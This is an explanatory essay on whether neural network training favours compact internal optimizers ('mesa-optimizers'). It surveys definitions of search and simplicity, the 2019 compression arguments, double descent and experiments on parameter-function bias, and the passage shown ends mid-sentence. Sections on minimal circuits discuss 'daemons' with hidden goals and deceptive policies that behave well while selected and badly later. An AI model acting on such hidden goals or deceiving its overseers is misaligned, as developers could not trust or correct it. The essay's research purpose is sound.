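# Whether training favours compact internal optimizers

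## What it means to say that training favours a compact internal optimizer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training automatically adjusts them until the function does some task well. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. Some AI safety researchers expect that this procedure will often be a search, meaning a short, general routine that looks for outputs or plans that score well on a goal. They argue that training favours simple solutions, and that such a routine is simpler than a long list of good answers. Critics reply that training favours some other kind of simplicity, or that search takes too much computation. The dispute matters for safety because a network that searches for ways to reach a goal may have a different goal from the one its developers trained it on, and may still be good at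 reaching it in situations that training never covered.

### From parameters to a policy

A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, presents the job of telling dogs from cats as finding a good map from those 30,000 numbers to a single one, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. The network's adjustable values, its parameters or weights, settle which map it computes. A loss function puts a number on how badly that map does on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers the number in small steps. If J is the loss and θᵢ is one of the parameters, each step replaces θᵢ with

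θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

where ∂J/∂θᵢ is the slope of the loss along that parameter and ε, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Hanada compares this to looking for low ground in the dark by letting a ball roll a little way, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball comes to rest in a hollow, which need not be the deepest one.

A trained network's policy is the map it computes from inputs to outputs. The picture classifier's policy maps pictures to labels, and a chess network's policy maps positions to moves.

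Two chess networks can have the same policy but compute it differently. One might turn the position into a move through layers of learned pattern responses, without generating any alternatives. Another might generate several moves, work out the likely replies to each, and output the move that comes out best. The chess program Leela, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines, pairs a network that proposes moves with a separate tree search that explores lines of play. In the training scheme the paper describes, each update pushes the network's policy towards the moves that the tree search visited most often. Programmers wrote that search, and it runs outside the network. The dispute is about whether training alone would produce something like that search inside the network.

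Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model of this kind in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the optimizing and the cap itself does no search. Similarly, winning at chess does not by itself show that a network is an internal optimizer. "Mesa-optimizer" also refers to the network as a whole and does not imply a smaller agent inside it.

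Usage of the term varies a little. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, mentions earlier work that applied it to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because they fit a regression to examples in their input. The paper sets that case aside as not agentic behaviour.

### Two meanings of "search"

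Much of the disagreement starts from the word "search", which people in this debate use in a narrow and a broad way.

On the narrow reading, search means generating several candidates, evaluating them, and returning the best. Ivan Vendrov, a critic of the idea that training selects for search, described it as "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences". The idea goes back to Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*. In Demski's terms, a selection process can try any element of a space of options, gets feedback on each one, and commits only to its final output. Demski contrasted this with control. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has only one flight and must use its sensors to steer as it goes, so it can't try many flights and keep the best. Selection and control can be nested. Playing a real game of chess is a control problem because moves can't be taken back,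 and a chess program typically handles it by running a selection process over imagined moves.

The broad reading comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defines general-purpose search as anything that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves it, however it works internally. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Their free time is scarce, so they first find a gap in their calendar and then pick a shop close to where they will be. They don't list complete shopping trips and rank them. Wentworth cares most that the process is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery can serve a new goal if given one.

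Some textbook cases show how much the readings differ. A* is a standard algorithm for finding routes, such as a driving route from Los Angeles to Seattle. It keeps a list of partial routes, such as one that has got as far as Sacramento, and gives each a score, which is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to Seattle. It extends the partial route with the lowest score, adds the results to the list, and repeats this until the route with the lowest score is one that reaches Seattle. A* is search on either reading, because it evaluates many candidates and accepts any start and any destination (though johnswentworth points out that the candidates are pieces of routes, and that A* does not generate whole Los Angeles–Seattle routes to compare). The straight-line estimate is a heuristic, a rule that gives a good answer or guides a search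 without comparing full candidates. The heuristics at issue in this debate are those a network has learned.

Gaussian elimination is harder to place. To solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, it subtracts the second equation from the first, which gives 2y = 6, so y is 3 and x is 7. The narrow reading excludes the method because it doesn't propose or test candidate pairs. Yet it can solve any system of linear equations that has a solution, and it is unclear whether that class of problems is wide enough to count. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on johnswentworth's essay, complained that the definition seems to include a close relative, matrix inversion, which he would call a powerful heuristic rather than proper search.

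A thermostat is not an optimizer under either reading. It measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off without comparing alternatives or returning a plan, and its target can only be changed to another temperature. Gaussian elimination fits only one of the readings, and a program that plays noughts and crosses by scoring every free square and taking the best one fits only the other. The program compares candidates, but it can only play noughts and crosses.

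*Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay from the alignment company Conjecture, adds natural selection and gradient descent to the list of contested cases, and takes the lack of agreement about them as evidence that the concept of search is confused. That seems fair, and it means that evidence against one kind of search may not count against the other. Showing that a network never enumerates moves, for example, rules out only candidate comparison.

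### Five measures of simplicity

The word "simple" is even more ambiguous. In this debate it refers to at least five different quantities, and a solution can do well on one and badly on another.

Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. It does not depend on running time, so a program that takes a billion years counts as no more complex than one of equal length that finishes at once. No general method can compute description length.

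Unlike description length, running time and circuit size count every repetition of a step. The size of a circuit is the number of elementary operations in it, such as AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit has no loops, so each repetition needs its own copy of the gates. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, says that circuit size differs from description length roughly on tasks where the program's running time must be much greater than its length. Like a circuit, a transformer passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. *Searching for Search* notes that a subroutine that has to run several times for one prediction must therefore exist separately in several places, unless the layers share weights.

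Sorting a list illustrates the difference. One way to sort ten different numbers is to shuffle them, check whether they are in order, and shuffle again if they are not. That program is about as short as a sorting program can be, and in a loose sense it compares candidates. But ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so it will need about that many shuffles on average. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and then merges the two, takes a few more lines to write and never needs more than 25 comparisons. With twenty items, merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons, while the shuffling program, at a billion shuffles a second, would take about 77 years on average. A third program could store a table with the right rearrangement for every possible order. For ten items the table would have millions of entries, but the program would have almost nothing left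 to compute once it found the right one.

Strictly speaking, these three programs share a single description length, because description length is a property of the behaviour and they all produce the same behaviour. The shuffling program is close to that length, while merge sort and the table are longer. Similarly, a network may not compute a policy in the shortest way, even if the policy has a short description.

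The number of parameters used is a measure closer to the network itself. It counts the parameters that are not zero or, more loosely, those the network could not do without. Jacot observes that this count changes in discrete steps, so it is not clear how training could minimize it directly. Two techniques help to estimate it in practice. Pruning removes weights, neurons or larger parts such as layers from a trained network, sometimes followed by further training. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

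The size of the weights usually means their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Developers often penalize large weights during training, a practice called weight decay. A solution with fewer parameters can have a larger norm. For example, a solution that uses one weight of 10 has a norm of 10, while one that uses twenty-five weights of 1 has a norm of 5.

Parameter volume is the share of all parameter settings, under some stated distribution, that implement a given behaviour. A behaviour with a larger volume is simpler in this sense. For example, suppose a toy network has two parameters, each drawn uniformly and independently from between 0 and 1. A behaviour that needs the first parameter to fall in a particular interval of width 0.1, and does not depend on the second, has a volume of 0.1. A behaviour that needs both parameters to fall in intervals of that width has a volume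 of 0.01, so a random draw is ten times less likely to produce it.

For real networks the volumes are absurdly small. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, used the distribution from which developers draw a network's parameters before training starts. They asked how likely a random draw would be to land in the region around a small trained language model, Pythia 31M, where outputs stay nearly the same as the model's own. Their estimate was about one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros, and their method is more likely to put such a figure too low than too high. The negative logarithm of a volume turns it into a number of bits, here about 1.2 billion. So volume yields a description length of a kind, but one under a code that the architecture and the starting distribution fix, which can be far longer than the shortest program.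 (A related quantity, the learning coefficient, tracks how fast the volume shrinks as the permitted loss does.)

### The claim as three premises

With these terms in place, the claim that training favours compact internal optimizers comes to this:

1. Among the parameter settings that fit the training data, training favours simple ones.
2. A network that searches is simple in that same sense, compared with one that stores its responses.
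3. Training can reach such a network.

If all of this holds, training will tend to produce networks that search.

The claim requires training to favour simplicity in the same sense in which search is simple. *Institutional AI* (2026), a recent restatement of the claim, argues that limited resources push training towards simpler representations, and that a mesa-optimizer can have very low Kolmogorov complexity while its behaviour is arbitrarily complex. Here search is simple in the sense of having a short description, so training must favour short descriptions too. An experiment showing that training prefers small weights would not be enough without evidence that small weights go with short programs. "Search" must also keep the same meaning throughout, since an argument that general-purpose planning is compact does not automatically apply to brute comparison of moves.

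The claim also depends on whether "compact" describes the whole network or only an optimizer inside it. A chess program with a short search routine and an enormous book of memorized openings is large and hard to compress, but it contains a compact optimizer. A network could likewise combine a small planning procedure with a very large store of knowledge, so we can't determine what its parts are just from how far the whole network can be compressed.

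The premise about reach is separate from the question of what a network can represent. Hanada shows how to build any logic circuit out of perceptrons, which are simple threshold units, and concludes that a network can carry out anything one can program on a computer. A large enough architecture therefore has some setting of its parameters that performs search. But *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) distinguishes the functions an architecture can realize from the narrower set that learning can reach with a given training method and data. Hubinger and colleagues describe an algorithm as reachable if training can arrive at it through more or less steady improvement. Search might not be reachable in this sense, because a partly formed search routine may perform no better than none.

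*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) needs two separate results for this reason. The paper constructs a transformer that explores a graph depth-first, following one branch until it runs out and then backing up. With k layers, the transformer looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 5 steps with five layers and 33 with eight. This construction shows that such a network exists, and a second proof shows that gradient-based training reaches it, given suitably curated training data in which the intermediate reasoning steps are written out.

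## The 2019 argument that compression favours search

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons why training might produce a network that searches. They argued that a search routine is a compressed form of the policy it produces, and that search copes well with varied situations because it can work out a good action for each one. Both reasons are theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

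### The maze

The compression argument concerns tasks that need a complex policy. Training generally favours learned algorithms of lower complexity, so on these tasks it should tend to produce a compressed version of the policy. One way to compress a policy is to exploit general features of the task instead of storing the right output for every input. A network that searches does this, because its parameters only have to encode how to find good actions, and it works out the details of the policy when it runs.

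The paper's example is a network that receives a maze as input and must output a path from start to finish. Suppose training uses a single maze with 5,000 forks, each with a left and a right turn. If the correct turns follow no pattern, a list of them takes 5,000 bits. A routine that reads the maze and finds a way through has the same length however big the maze is. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits (the paper gives no figures; these are illustrative). Training that selects for short programs would favour the routine, even though the network only ever has to solve one maze. If the maze had 200 forks, the list would be shorter and training would favour that instead.

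The list and the routine are different policies that agree on the training maze. In a new maze, the routine still works, but an agent following the list repeats the old turns and hits a wall. So a preference for short programs could give a network a general ability that its training task didn't require.

The example applies only if training selects for low description length. It also leaves open what kind of routine training would select. Someone who enters a maze through its outer wall and keeps their right hand on the wall will eventually reach an exit in the outer wall. This rule is very short, but it isn't search in the narrow sense, because it never involves comparing routes. A general method can therefore be shorter than a list of answers, but the shortest general method may still be a heuristic.

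Hubinger and colleagues expect compression to favour search most where the details vary a lot but the high-level structure stays the same. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but tree search guided by heuristics works well in all of them. Random noise has no structure for a classifier to compress. Noughts and crosses doesn't need search, since a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

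### Dividing optimization power among many tasks

The argument from varied situations comes with a small mathematical model that measures optimization power in bits. One bit halves the space of options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that any given level of performance needs some minimum number of bits. These can come from training, which tunes the network in advance, or from search the network does when it runs.

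(It isn't obvious how to count the halvings that gradient descent performs. In the comments on the forum version of the argument, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader in effect suggested the parameter volume of all settings that reach the same loss or a lower one, converted into bits.)

Suppose the environment comes in N different instances, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a network that can apply x bits of search to whatever instance it meets. It spends the rest on tuning, which it has to divide among the N instances. The search needs no dividing, because the network can direct all of it at the instance in front of it. The best amount of search is then the x that maximizes

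(P − f(x))/N + x

provided that f(x) is no larger than P.

The paper leaves the cost function f open. As an illustration, let building an x-bit optimizer cost x² bits. The slope of the expression is then 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. So the best amount of search rises in proportion to the number of instances, until x reaches the square root of P and nothing remains for tuning. With P = 10,000 the numbers come out like this:

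| Instances (N) | Search (x) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With two instances, search is hardly worth having. With a thousand, it supplies ten times as much optimization as tuning could.

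This result depends on two assumptions, but not on the choice of x². The first is that tuning for one instance doesn't help with any other. If every instance could use the same policy, tuning would count in full for each, and the expression would become P − x² + x, which is largest at x = ½ for any number of instances. The second is that the optimization power needed to build the optimizer does not depend on N. If it were N·x², the expression would become P/N − x² + x, and the best x would again be at most ½.

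Hubinger and colleagues defend the second assumption on the ground that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment. A commenter called this plainly false, because a usable optimizer needs knowledge about its environment built in. Finding the longest path through a network of one-way links, for example, is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops, and an optimizer has to know that to benefit from it. One of the authors agreed that the cost would vary. He replied that the model only needs it to vary less than the amount of optimization that different environments call for. Another commenter questioned the first assumption, pointing out that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with one and the same prediction policy. (Later experiments have varied the diversity of training tasks directly.)

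The illustrative x² formula also favours search in one respect, because it assumes that the first few bits of search take very little training. Suppose instead that training has to use 2,500 of its 10,000 bits before the network can search at all, and x² after that. Search then improves the result only when there are more than 100 instances.

*Institutional AI* claims that encoding a policy directly would take exponentially more parameters as environments become more varied, which is a stronger claim than the 2019 model supports. In the model, the amount of tuning needed to handle every instance separately grows only in proportion to the number of instances, N. It grows exponentially if N does. For example, N doubles with each independent yes-or-no feature of the environment, so 30 such features give about a billion instances.

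A long exchange in the comments was about chess. The best chess programs of the time used a tree search written by programmers. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without one would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play well. A critic expected that a large enough bundle of heuristics would be sufficient. The critic added that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero searched so effectively because it had a perfect simulator, the rules of the game, and that the systems that played the video games Dota and StarCraft didn't use such a search. One co-author answered that AlphaZero without its tree search played at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman. He suspected that the network was already doing some search by itself.

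Another commenter then described a game in which heuristics would hardly help. Two players take turns adding a letter to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after each turn. One bit of the final string decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no pattern to learn, so trying out the continuations seems to be the only way to choose a good letter. The critic accepted this and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but did not yet know how to define "realistic". The disagreement is therefore about how much exploitable structure real tasks have, and the formula assumes an answer by making every instance's policy distinct.

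### Where a bias towards simplicity would come from

The compression argument also depends on training favouring compressed policies, and Hubinger and colleagues name three sources of such a bias. Developers can impose it explicitly by penalizing large weights, making parts of the network share weights, or keeping the connections sparse. It can be implicit in the architecture, since networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without a penalty. It can also come from limited capacity, because a network of a given size can only represent so much, so training for high performance has to use that capacity efficiently.

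Penalizing large weights reduces their norm, and sharing weights reduces the number of parameters, but the maze argument requires short programs. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They find it fairly plausible that training would produce an optimizer if it looked for the shortest source code that solves a task, but they say it is less clear how far realistic training methods select for one.

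The first of their three more specific reservations was that training may not reach a search routine, because a partly formed one may bring no gain. Whether training can complete the routine depends on how well it can get through stretches where performance doesn't improve.

Running time was the second. A network that searches does work on every input that training could have done once and stored, so a penalty on running time should favour ready-made heuristics. A network that can save intermediate results and come back to them, such as a recurrent one, has more time to finish a search and feels this penalty less. (A feedforward network, which needs a fresh copy of the machinery for each pass through a loop, is at a particular disadvantage, as critics argued in 2022.)

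The last reservation concerns what they call an information funnel. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain's structure only indirectly, and this puts pressure on that structure to be compressible. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so no comparable bottleneck limits what it can write into a network. This difference weakens the analogy with evolution that usually accompanies the argument, including in Hanada and the 2019 paper, which both give humans as the standard example of an optimizer produced by another optimizer.

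### Minimal circuits

If selecting for short programs favours search and penalizing running time discourages it, selecting for efficient computation might keep unwanted optimizers out. Paul Christiano had already raised a version of this question in *Open question* (2018), where he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with goals of its own that solves the problem only because doing so currently serves those goals. Such a system might stop predicting well once selection no longer removed poor predictors.

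Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours short programs regardless of how long they run. He suspected they are not a problem for the smallest circuit. A daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well. A circuit that predicted well without this step would be smaller, so the daemon can't be the smallest circuit.

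This is hard to turn into a proof because the terms are vague, and because a daemon's reasoning may be so entangled with the useful computation, or even deliberately scrambled, that no efficient procedure could remove the daemon from the circuit. Christiano also thought the question mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods are strongly biased towards simplicity, but he valued it as practice for harder questions.

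In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues made a conjecture they labelled speculative: that a minimal circuit cannot be a mesa-optimizer, whether "minimal" refers to the number of gates or to the longest chain of gates from input to output. This goes further than Christiano's question, which was about systems with ulterior motives, because it would rule out internal search of any kind.

Three months later, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argued for a different answer. Hubinger considered a set of tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". He assumed that the smallest circuit that handles all of them does some machine learning, first finding a good policy for the given task and then running it. He also assumed that for one of the tasks this learning finds a deceptive policy, one that behaves well while it is being selected and badly later. He then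 merged the tasks into one large task that begins by presenting one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit, so it will sometimes find and run a deceptive policy.

Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit would learn rather than store the answers, because a store grows with every new problem and a learning procedure does not. If the learning procedure takes a million gates and each stored answer takes 500, for example, the store is larger once there are more than 2,000 problems.

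A commenter objected that the smallest circuit for a task should contain the finished policy and leave out the learning. People use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write the program directly, the commenter argued, but that difficulty doesn't affect which circuit is smallest. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. If the task covers enough functions, he found it hard to imagine anything much faster than gradient descent. The commenter agreed that search would beat a lookup table on such a task but still expected good heuristics to beat search.

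Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the premise about learning. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task has a deceptive smallest circuit. The rest of the argument depends on whether the premises are plausible, and Hubinger agreed that the premise about learning was included to make them plausible. If that premise is true, it alone refutes the June conjecture, because a circuit that trains a model is searching through models. A penalty on circuit size would then favour stored answers when there are few problems and might favour search when there are many, as in the N-instance model.

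### Double descent

Limited capacity, the third source of simplicity bias, should matter less as networks grow. Hubinger himself asked why being compressed would favour mesa-optimizers in a very large network. His answer, in December 2019, relied on a phenomenon called double descent.

Traditional statistics predicts that as a model gets more parameters, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, because the model starts to fit the noise in its training data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed that in neural networks the error can then fall a second time. They found the effect in image classification with some deliberately wrong labels, and in machine translation. The error peaks around the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all its training data. OpenAI's post *Deep double descent* gives an intuition for the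 peak. At the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit all the data, including the noise, and it is a bad one. Larger models can fit the data in many ways, and stochastic gradient descent (the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data) somehow finds a good one. The post leaves open why this happens.

Hubinger considered two networks that both fit their training data perfectly, where the larger one does better on new examples. Since both fit equally well, he reasoned, the difference must come from which of the many fitting solutions training favours. If training roughly favours simple solutions, the larger network's solution is simpler. Pressure towards simplicity, and so towards compressed policies such as mesa-optimizers, would then persist as networks grow. He meant simpler in "essential complexity", which is what would remain if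 one could somehow leave out the noise in the weights. He did not think the larger network's literal description length was lower, because its weights contain a lot of noise.

In linear models, a larger model can be simpler when simplicity is measured by the norm of the weights. Suppose a model has to output 1 and has a single input, whose value is 0.1. Its weight must be 10. Now add a second input whose value is 1. Many pairs of weights fit, and the pair with the smallest norm is roughly 0.1 and 0.99, with a norm just under 1. The larger model fits equally well with about a tenth of the norm. It is also less sensitive to errors in the first input, where an error of 0.01 moves the small model's output by 0.1 and the large model's by about 0.001. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains double descent along these lines. At the threshold, the fitted model is extremely sensitive to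 noise, and far beyond it training may select a smoother or lower-norm solution. But the larger model in the example has two weights to write down instead of one, so its description is no shorter even though its norm is smaller.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, connects large models to description length more directly. He uses a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the model, given its architecture. With 50,000 training examples, a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits will, with 95 per cent confidence, have an error rate on new data at most 26 percentage points above its training error. For one that compresses to 1,000 bits, the margin is about 8 points. A network with billions of parameters can still compress well, so Hubinger's idea that a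 large network may be simple is reasonable. However, the theorem holds whether or not training favours short descriptions, so it can't show that training favours them. Wilson also reproduces double descent in a linear model built on random features, which can't perform internal search.

Researchers are still studying the cause of the peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image networks of different widths on data with some or all of the labels replaced at random. They compared networks from ordinary training with the averaged predictions of many sampled networks. With purely random labels and ten classes, the best possible loss is about 2.303, which a model gets by giving every class the same probability. Near the threshold, networks from ordinary training had an average loss of 8.659, while the averaged predictions stayed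 at 2.303. The averaged predictions also showed no pronounced peak with 20 per cent random labels. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on one fitted network at the size where single fits are least reliable. This makes the second descent weaker evidence about simplicity, because some of it is recovery from that unreliability.

Double descent may also have little to do with the networks that safety researchers worry about. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that common practices such as stopping training early may explain this. In 2019, one critic of Hubinger's argument said that the largest GPT-2 model still underfitted its data and that powerful systems would probably do the same. The critic added that the case for mesa-optimizers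 shouldn't need double descent, since human brains seem to count as mesa-optimizers despite being nowhere near fitting all their data.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) provides some better evidence that training favours short descriptions. It compared neural networks with ideal compressors, which minimise the combined length of the rule they use and the data that the rule fails to predict. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features along the same path as the compressors as the amount of data grew. The paper examined which features a network relies on, but did not compare a search routine with stored answers.

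A commenter on Hubinger's double descent argument explained that even if training favours compressible functions, it may not favour mesa-optimizers. Mesa-optimizers are compressible, and the functions that gradient descent finds may be too, but the set of compressible functions is large and the two groups could occupy different parts of it. The commenter suspected that gradient descent favours smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually with the input. Smooth functions aren't always compressible, since one that wanders at random can take a long time to describe, and a tall square wave is easy to describe but not smooth.

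The commenter also distinguished a function that could be compressed from one that training has actually compressed. If a network merely behaves as though it followed one general method, but spreads the work over many separate pieces, we have little reason to expect it to apply that method in a completely new situation. The maze routine solves new mazes because the network really contains the short program. The commenter still expected description length to matter in the long run, arguing that a very capable system would have to remove redundancy in its own thinking to stay competitive.

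## Experiments since 2018 on whether most parameter settings compute simple functions

Researchers can test part of the premise that training favours simple solutions by repeatedly drawing an untrained network's parameters at random and recording which function the network computes. If a simple function turns up far more often than a complex one, the settings that compute it fill a larger volume of parameter space. A training method that chose roughly at random among the settings that fit the data would then probably arrive at a simple function.

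### Counting the functions of a small network

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each parameter setting to the function it computes. Many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the function.

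To find out how unevenly parameter settings are distributed among functions, they used a network small enough for the same function to come up repeatedly. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a list of 128 output bits, the truth table, describes a function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them.

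They drew between ten million and ten billion parameter settings. Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas even the largest sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats if all the functions had been equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one accounted for roughly 1.1 per cent of draws and the hundredth for about one in 8,900. If this formula holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, since a sample of ten billion can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion. Drawing the parameters from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution gave similar results.

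The complexity score came from Lempel–Ziv compression, which cuts a string into "words" and starts a new one at each stretch that has not appeared before. A repetitive truth table needs few words. The score is the number of words, averaged over reading the table forwards and backwards, times 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128). A function that always gives the same output scores 7, and one that needs twelve words scores 84. The functions that came up often all had low scores. Two other complexity measures gave a similar pattern. One was the length of a short logical formula for the function, and the other was how often changing one input changes the output.

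For a larger case, they examined how a four-layer image network with random parameters would label 1,000 colour photographs from CIFAR10, a standard dataset. They measured a labelling's complexity by the share of images that are very close to a differently labelled input. Labellings that were simpler by this measure were again more probable, although here they approximated the probabilities instead of counting.

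### A bound that runs one way

The theory behind the experiment comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, which is about maps in general. Applied to networks, it gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that a random parameter setting computes the function f. K(f) is an approximate description length, such as the Lempel–Ziv score, because nobody can compute the exact length. The numbers a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum possible P(f).

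Suppose one parameter setting in a thousand computes a function f. Given a description of the network, one can construct a code that gives more common functions shorter codewords, and f then needs only about ten bits. The network's architecture plus those ten bits is a short description of f, so a function with no short description can't be common. The argument requires that the architecture be easy to describe and that there be many more parameter settings than functions.

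This shows that common functions are simple, but a simple function could still be rare. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* likewise states that complex outputs must have low probability, so outputs with high probability must be simple. A network that could only compute constant functions would satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the theory doesn't prove that a map is biased, only what form the bias takes if there is one.

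Joar Skalse, who worked with two of these researchers on a later study, gave an example of a simple function that takes up little volume in parameter space. The identity function copies a string of bits from input to output, and a program for it is about as short as programs get. But a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, learns it badly. If the training examples are all odd numbers in binary, the last bit is always 1, and the network doesn't reliably copy the final 0 of an even number. It has no compact way to represent "do the same for every position", so it has to learn the link for each bit separately. Skalse gave this example in an online discussion where another participant had suggested that the relevant kind of simplicity was really smoothness, and he pointed out that the identity function is also very smooth.

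*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so these outputs can't account for much of the total probability. A random draw will therefore usually give a function whose probability is close to the bound. This helps predict what a typical network does, but it doesn't help establish that a particular simple function is common.

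The maze argument of 2019 relies on the claim that its search routine occupies a large volume of parameter space because the routine has a short description. The bound supports only the reverse inference, from a policy's large volume to the existence of a short description. Experiments would have to determine whether policies that need search are among the simple functions with large volumes or among the exceptions, which are simple but have small volumes.

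The compression score can also rate a function as complex when a short program computes it. One short program can produce millions of binary digits of π, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor finds no repetition in the first 128 and scores them as complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore say the bound is useful only if, among other conditions, the map doesn't mainly produce pseudorandom outputs. A winning policy for the hash-function game that a commenter proposed in 2019 would also score as complex, because its table of moves would look like noise even though the policy can be written as a short search over continuations. So the experiments can miss the functions that search compresses most.

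### Whether gradient descent follows volume

Results from random sampling are relevant here only if training behaves like random sampling. To test this, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends at a given function once the network fits its training data. They compared it with the probability that random parameters compute that function, counting only parameters that fit the same data.

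In their main test, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each learned to sort 10,000 images of handwritten digits into odd and even. They treated two trained networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 further images, which leaves about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible functions. They trained the network a million times from different starting points to measure how often training produced each function. Random parameters would almost never fit all 10,000 labels, so they estimated how often those that did fit would compute each function by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a random network with infinitely wide layers.

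The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although an average function had a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the total under either method. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random-sampling probability. The probabilities also agreed fairly well for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the parameter-function map, and that SGD is responsible for second-order differences.

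Hubinger found this surprising. He took it as strong evidence that the architecture matters more than SGD, but he had trouble reconciling it with theoretical arguments and with small experiments of his own in which gradient descent and random search gave different results. He also wondered whether the result would scale, since the quirks of gradient descent might matter more with more training. He later thought that random search is a good first-order approximation and that it is unclear how much the second-order effects matter. In the paper's experiments with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, the agreement persisted after the network had gone through the training data 64 more times without an error. That is still very little training compared with what a large language model gets.

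Another question is whether a Gaussian process is a fair substitute for random draws from a finite network. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe conflicting results on this. Chiang and colleagues had proposed the "volume hypothesis", that networks generalize without help from gradient descent because, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data occupy much more volume. Peleg and Hein tested it in 2024 by guessing parameters at random until a network fitted its data. These networks did worse than ones trained with SGD, and Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier, more favourable result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the initial weights and normalized the loss. But guessing is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular physics and much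 more data, and found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as networks trained with highly tuned SGD, or better.

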